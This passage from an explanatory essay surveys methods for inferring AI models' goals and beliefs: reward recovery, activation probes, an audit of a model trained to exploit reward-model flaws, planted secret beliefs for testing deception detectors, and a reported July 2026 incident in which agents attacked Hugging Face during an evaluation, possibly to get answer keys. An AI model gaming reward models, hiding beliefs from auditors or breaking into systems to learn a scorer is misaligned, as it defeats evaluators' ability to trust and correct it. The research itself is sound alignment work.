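plus a constant for each prompt. If β is 1 and training raises the probability of an output from 10 to 20 percent, its reward is 0.69 higher than that of an output whose probability stayed the same. The same formula gives a reward for any change to the model, including random damage, as long as no probability is zero. A recovered reward is therefore informative only if it is simpler than the list of changes or predicts something new.

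In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) compared rewards inferred from language models' outputs with the known reward used in training. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward. They then collected 20,000 pairs, each with one output from the original model and one from the retrained model. Assuming that the retrained model's output was better, they inferred a reward for any text. Their work builds on a 2025 study by Jared Joselowitz and colleagues, which used inverse reinforcement learning in a similar way but weighted every pair equally. Patel and colleagues give extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

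The table shows each method's results for one of the models. The first measure is the chance that the fitted reward ranks a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one. The second is the fitted reward's distance from the true reward, ignoring differences in scale and zero point. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for the exact opposite. Each method has two versions, which fit the reward to the pairs in different ways.

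| Method | Chance of correct ranking | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.894 and 0.885 | 0.686 and 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, found with true labels | 0.904 and 0.909 | 0.669 and 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures, found without labels | 0.898 and 0.922 | 0.850 and 0.822 |

The paper's figures show that the method without labels is the furthest from the true reward, although the text says it is the closest. The same method is the best at sorting texts into good and bad. Sorting requires only that the reward put each text on the right side of a line, while the distance also depends on how much better one text is than another. An auditor who wants to know what a model was trained to pursue needs a small distance, and the new method increased it when used without labels.

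Patel and colleagues also retrained an original model with the recovered rewards. About 6 percent of its outputs were toxic with the new method's reward, compared with about 9 percent for the standard method and 4 percent for the true reward. This is a good test because it puts the reward to use, and it shows that the reward works for a purpose that was already known.

Their theorem is that requiring a larger margin on failures leaves fewer compatible rewards, counted as lists of numbers. But the requirement excludes hardly any rankings unless something limits the size of the rewards. A reward that puts the better text ahead by 0.1 meets a required margin of 1 if we multiply it by ten, which changes no ranking. The pairs also came only from prompts likely to provoke toxic text. The recovered reward could therefore be almost anything on other subjects, as it could for corridor cells that the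 system never visits, and an unintended goal might well concern those subjects.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, may provide information that its behavior doesn't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moved to a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The prompt stated the goal. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict what was in each cell. The better probe was right about 70 percent of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but represented the walls poorly.

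This makes it possible to check whether a mistaken move would have been right on the grid as the model represented it. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. But on an open grid, two of the four moves are usually optimal, so a mistaken move has a fair chance of being optimal on an inaccurate grid by luck. Overall, 82.5 percent of the moves were optimal on the decoded grid and about 87 percent on the true one. If the model acted on its own representation and the probe read it accurately, more moves should have been optimal on the decoded grid than on the true one.

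The researchers suggest that the probe loses information by choosing only the single most likely position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. Part of that gain is automatic, because allowing more positions makes more moves optimal for at least one of them. To show that the maps explain more than the grid does, an analyst would have to subtract the share of random moves that would also count as optimal, as Selten's score does.

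Another probe used the model's activations to predict its plan. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe predicted its next move 66 percent of the time. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves exactly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves. However, altering them in a single layer, at the tokens that the probes read, did not change the model's choices, so the information that the probes found may not be what guides its behavior.

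The agent also sometimes went for a key that was useless for reaching the goal. In a grid with such a key, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the agent picked it up in 67 percent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. We couldn't have predicted this behavior from a reward given only for reaching the goal square.

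Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave recognizable traces inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small linear classifiers, each on one of two artificial tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights, and it did no better than chance. They acknowledge that their classification method may be at fault, but they think most pairs of goals look alike in the weights because so many different weights can serve the same goal.

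The result doesn't generalize far. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two kinds of network behave differently, the information is in the weights, even if a probe can't extract it. Running each network on examples from both tasks could reveal it. The experiment also used raw weights, whereas the study of GPT-OSS-20B used activations during a task. Rajcic and Søgaard raise another objection, which does apply to activations. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, with nothing inside it that represents cheese, so what it is looking for depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings.

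### When an internal state counts as a belief

Decoding a position from a model's activations doesn't show that the model believes it is there. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor proposed a stricter condition in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021). An analyst assigns a belief to each internal state and chooses a model of how observations depend on the world. The assignment is consistent if, whenever an observation moves the system from one state to another, updating the first state's belief on that observation with Bayes's formula gives the second state's belief.

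Suppose a counter goes up by 1 each time the corridor's lamp points left and down by 1 each time it points right. The lamp is correct 80 percent of the time, so each signal changes the odds by a factor of 4. It is consistent to treat a count of n as odds of 4ⁿ to 1 that the reward is on the left. Now suppose the counter cannot go above 3. At a count of 3, another left signal should raise the odds from 64:1 to 256:1, but the count stays the same. If the lamp is 80 percent accurate and a count of 0 means even odds, there is no consistent way to assign odds to the counts.

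The condition rules out some devices only because the lamp's reliability and the starting odds are fixed. If the analyst may assume that the lamp is unrelated to the reward, every state can represent the same unchanging belief, so any device meets the condition, including the counter that stops at 3. The counter without a limit also fits a lamp that is right 60 percent of the time, with odds of 1.5ⁿ. To apply the condition to a language model, a researcher would therefore have to specify in advance what the model is supposed to believe about how its inputs arise.

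### Models with a planted objective

Researchers can test a method for finding a model's goals on a model whose goal they already know. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use to score outputs. They first trained it on invented documents about such flaws, including a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited flaws that it had only read about. We would expect this if the model aimed for high scores from reward models, but not if it had only learned a separate habit for each flaw it was rewarded for exploiting.

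Four teams who didn't know about this training then investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Because the teams worked blind, they could have named a wrong objective, so their success is informative. However, the training data included documents describing the flaws the model exploited, and there would be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident.

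Planting something in a model also doesn't guarantee that the model adopts it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had hoped to study deception by planting beliefs in models and then treating those beliefs as known. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they conclude that this isn't so simple, because researchers have to check whether the planting succeeded using the same methods they would use on any other model. One study they cite found that training on invented documents sometimes fails to implant a belief, more often when the belief is implausible.

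Whether a model holds a planted secret belief is especially hard to check. If researchers train a model never to reveal the belief, asking the model can't confirm it. Smith and colleagues think it more promising to plant beliefs that affect other behavior. In one later set of models, for example, the model believes that the user is of a particular gender and doesn't admit it, but the belief influences its answers. An auditor can then test a guess about the belief by checking whether the answers change as they should if the guess is right. Smith and colleagues warn that even then, the model may only be acting as if it held the belief.

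### Two unknowns and one observation

Smith and colleagues explain why it is harder to attribute desires and beliefs to language models than to animals. If we know any two of an agent's desires, beliefs and actions, we can often guess the third. We can usually assume that animals want food, safety or a mate, and so infer their beliefs from their actions. We know neither the desires nor the beliefs of language models, so the attribution is "very underdetermined".

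Experiments can normally separate two explanations of a behavior by changing what the agent believes. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at a skeptical owner, the second explanation is more likely. Changing a language model's prompt, however, may alter its beliefs or lead it to play a character. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as Bernie Sanders and then as Donald Trump, the two sets of measured utilities had a correlation of only 0.13. The utilities measured without such an instruction may also belong to a character, the helpful assistant that developers train models to be.

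Smith and colleagues don't conclude that talk of goals is useless. Like Dennett, they ascribe a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behavior. Several beliefs may then predict the behavior equally well, with no fact about which one the system really has. For example, someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The dispute is therefore partly about how precisely a goal can be described. "The model tries to please its graders" can be a well-tested claim even if there is no fact about whether the model wants high scores, approval, or whatever usually leads to them.

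Smith and colleagues expect better evidence from systems that act as well as talk, because observers can see an agent do something that contradicts what it says. One example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents may have wanted the answer keys, or they may have wanted to know how the evaluation's scorer worked. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined their behavior and reasoning and judged in August that the attack seemed to be motivated primarily by understanding the scorer.

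An agent looking for the keys and an agent studying the scorer would search in similar places, so much of their behavior would be the same. Written reasoning can help distinguish the two aims. Smith and colleagues accept it as evidence for current models, which still struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them out, but they expect it to become less reliable. Even an accurate record might show only an intermediate aim, since an agent can study the scorer in order to get a high score and could use the keys for the same purpose.

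A further experiment could distinguish the motives better. Researchers could run copies of the agents in a sealed environment with the answer keys in plain sight. Agents that wanted the keys would use them and stop searching, while agents that wanted to understand the scorer would keep investigating it. Agents that wanted a high score by any means would also use the keys, so the researchers would need another run in which using the keys did not raise the score. The results might differ between runs, since different agents in the same attack could have had different aims.
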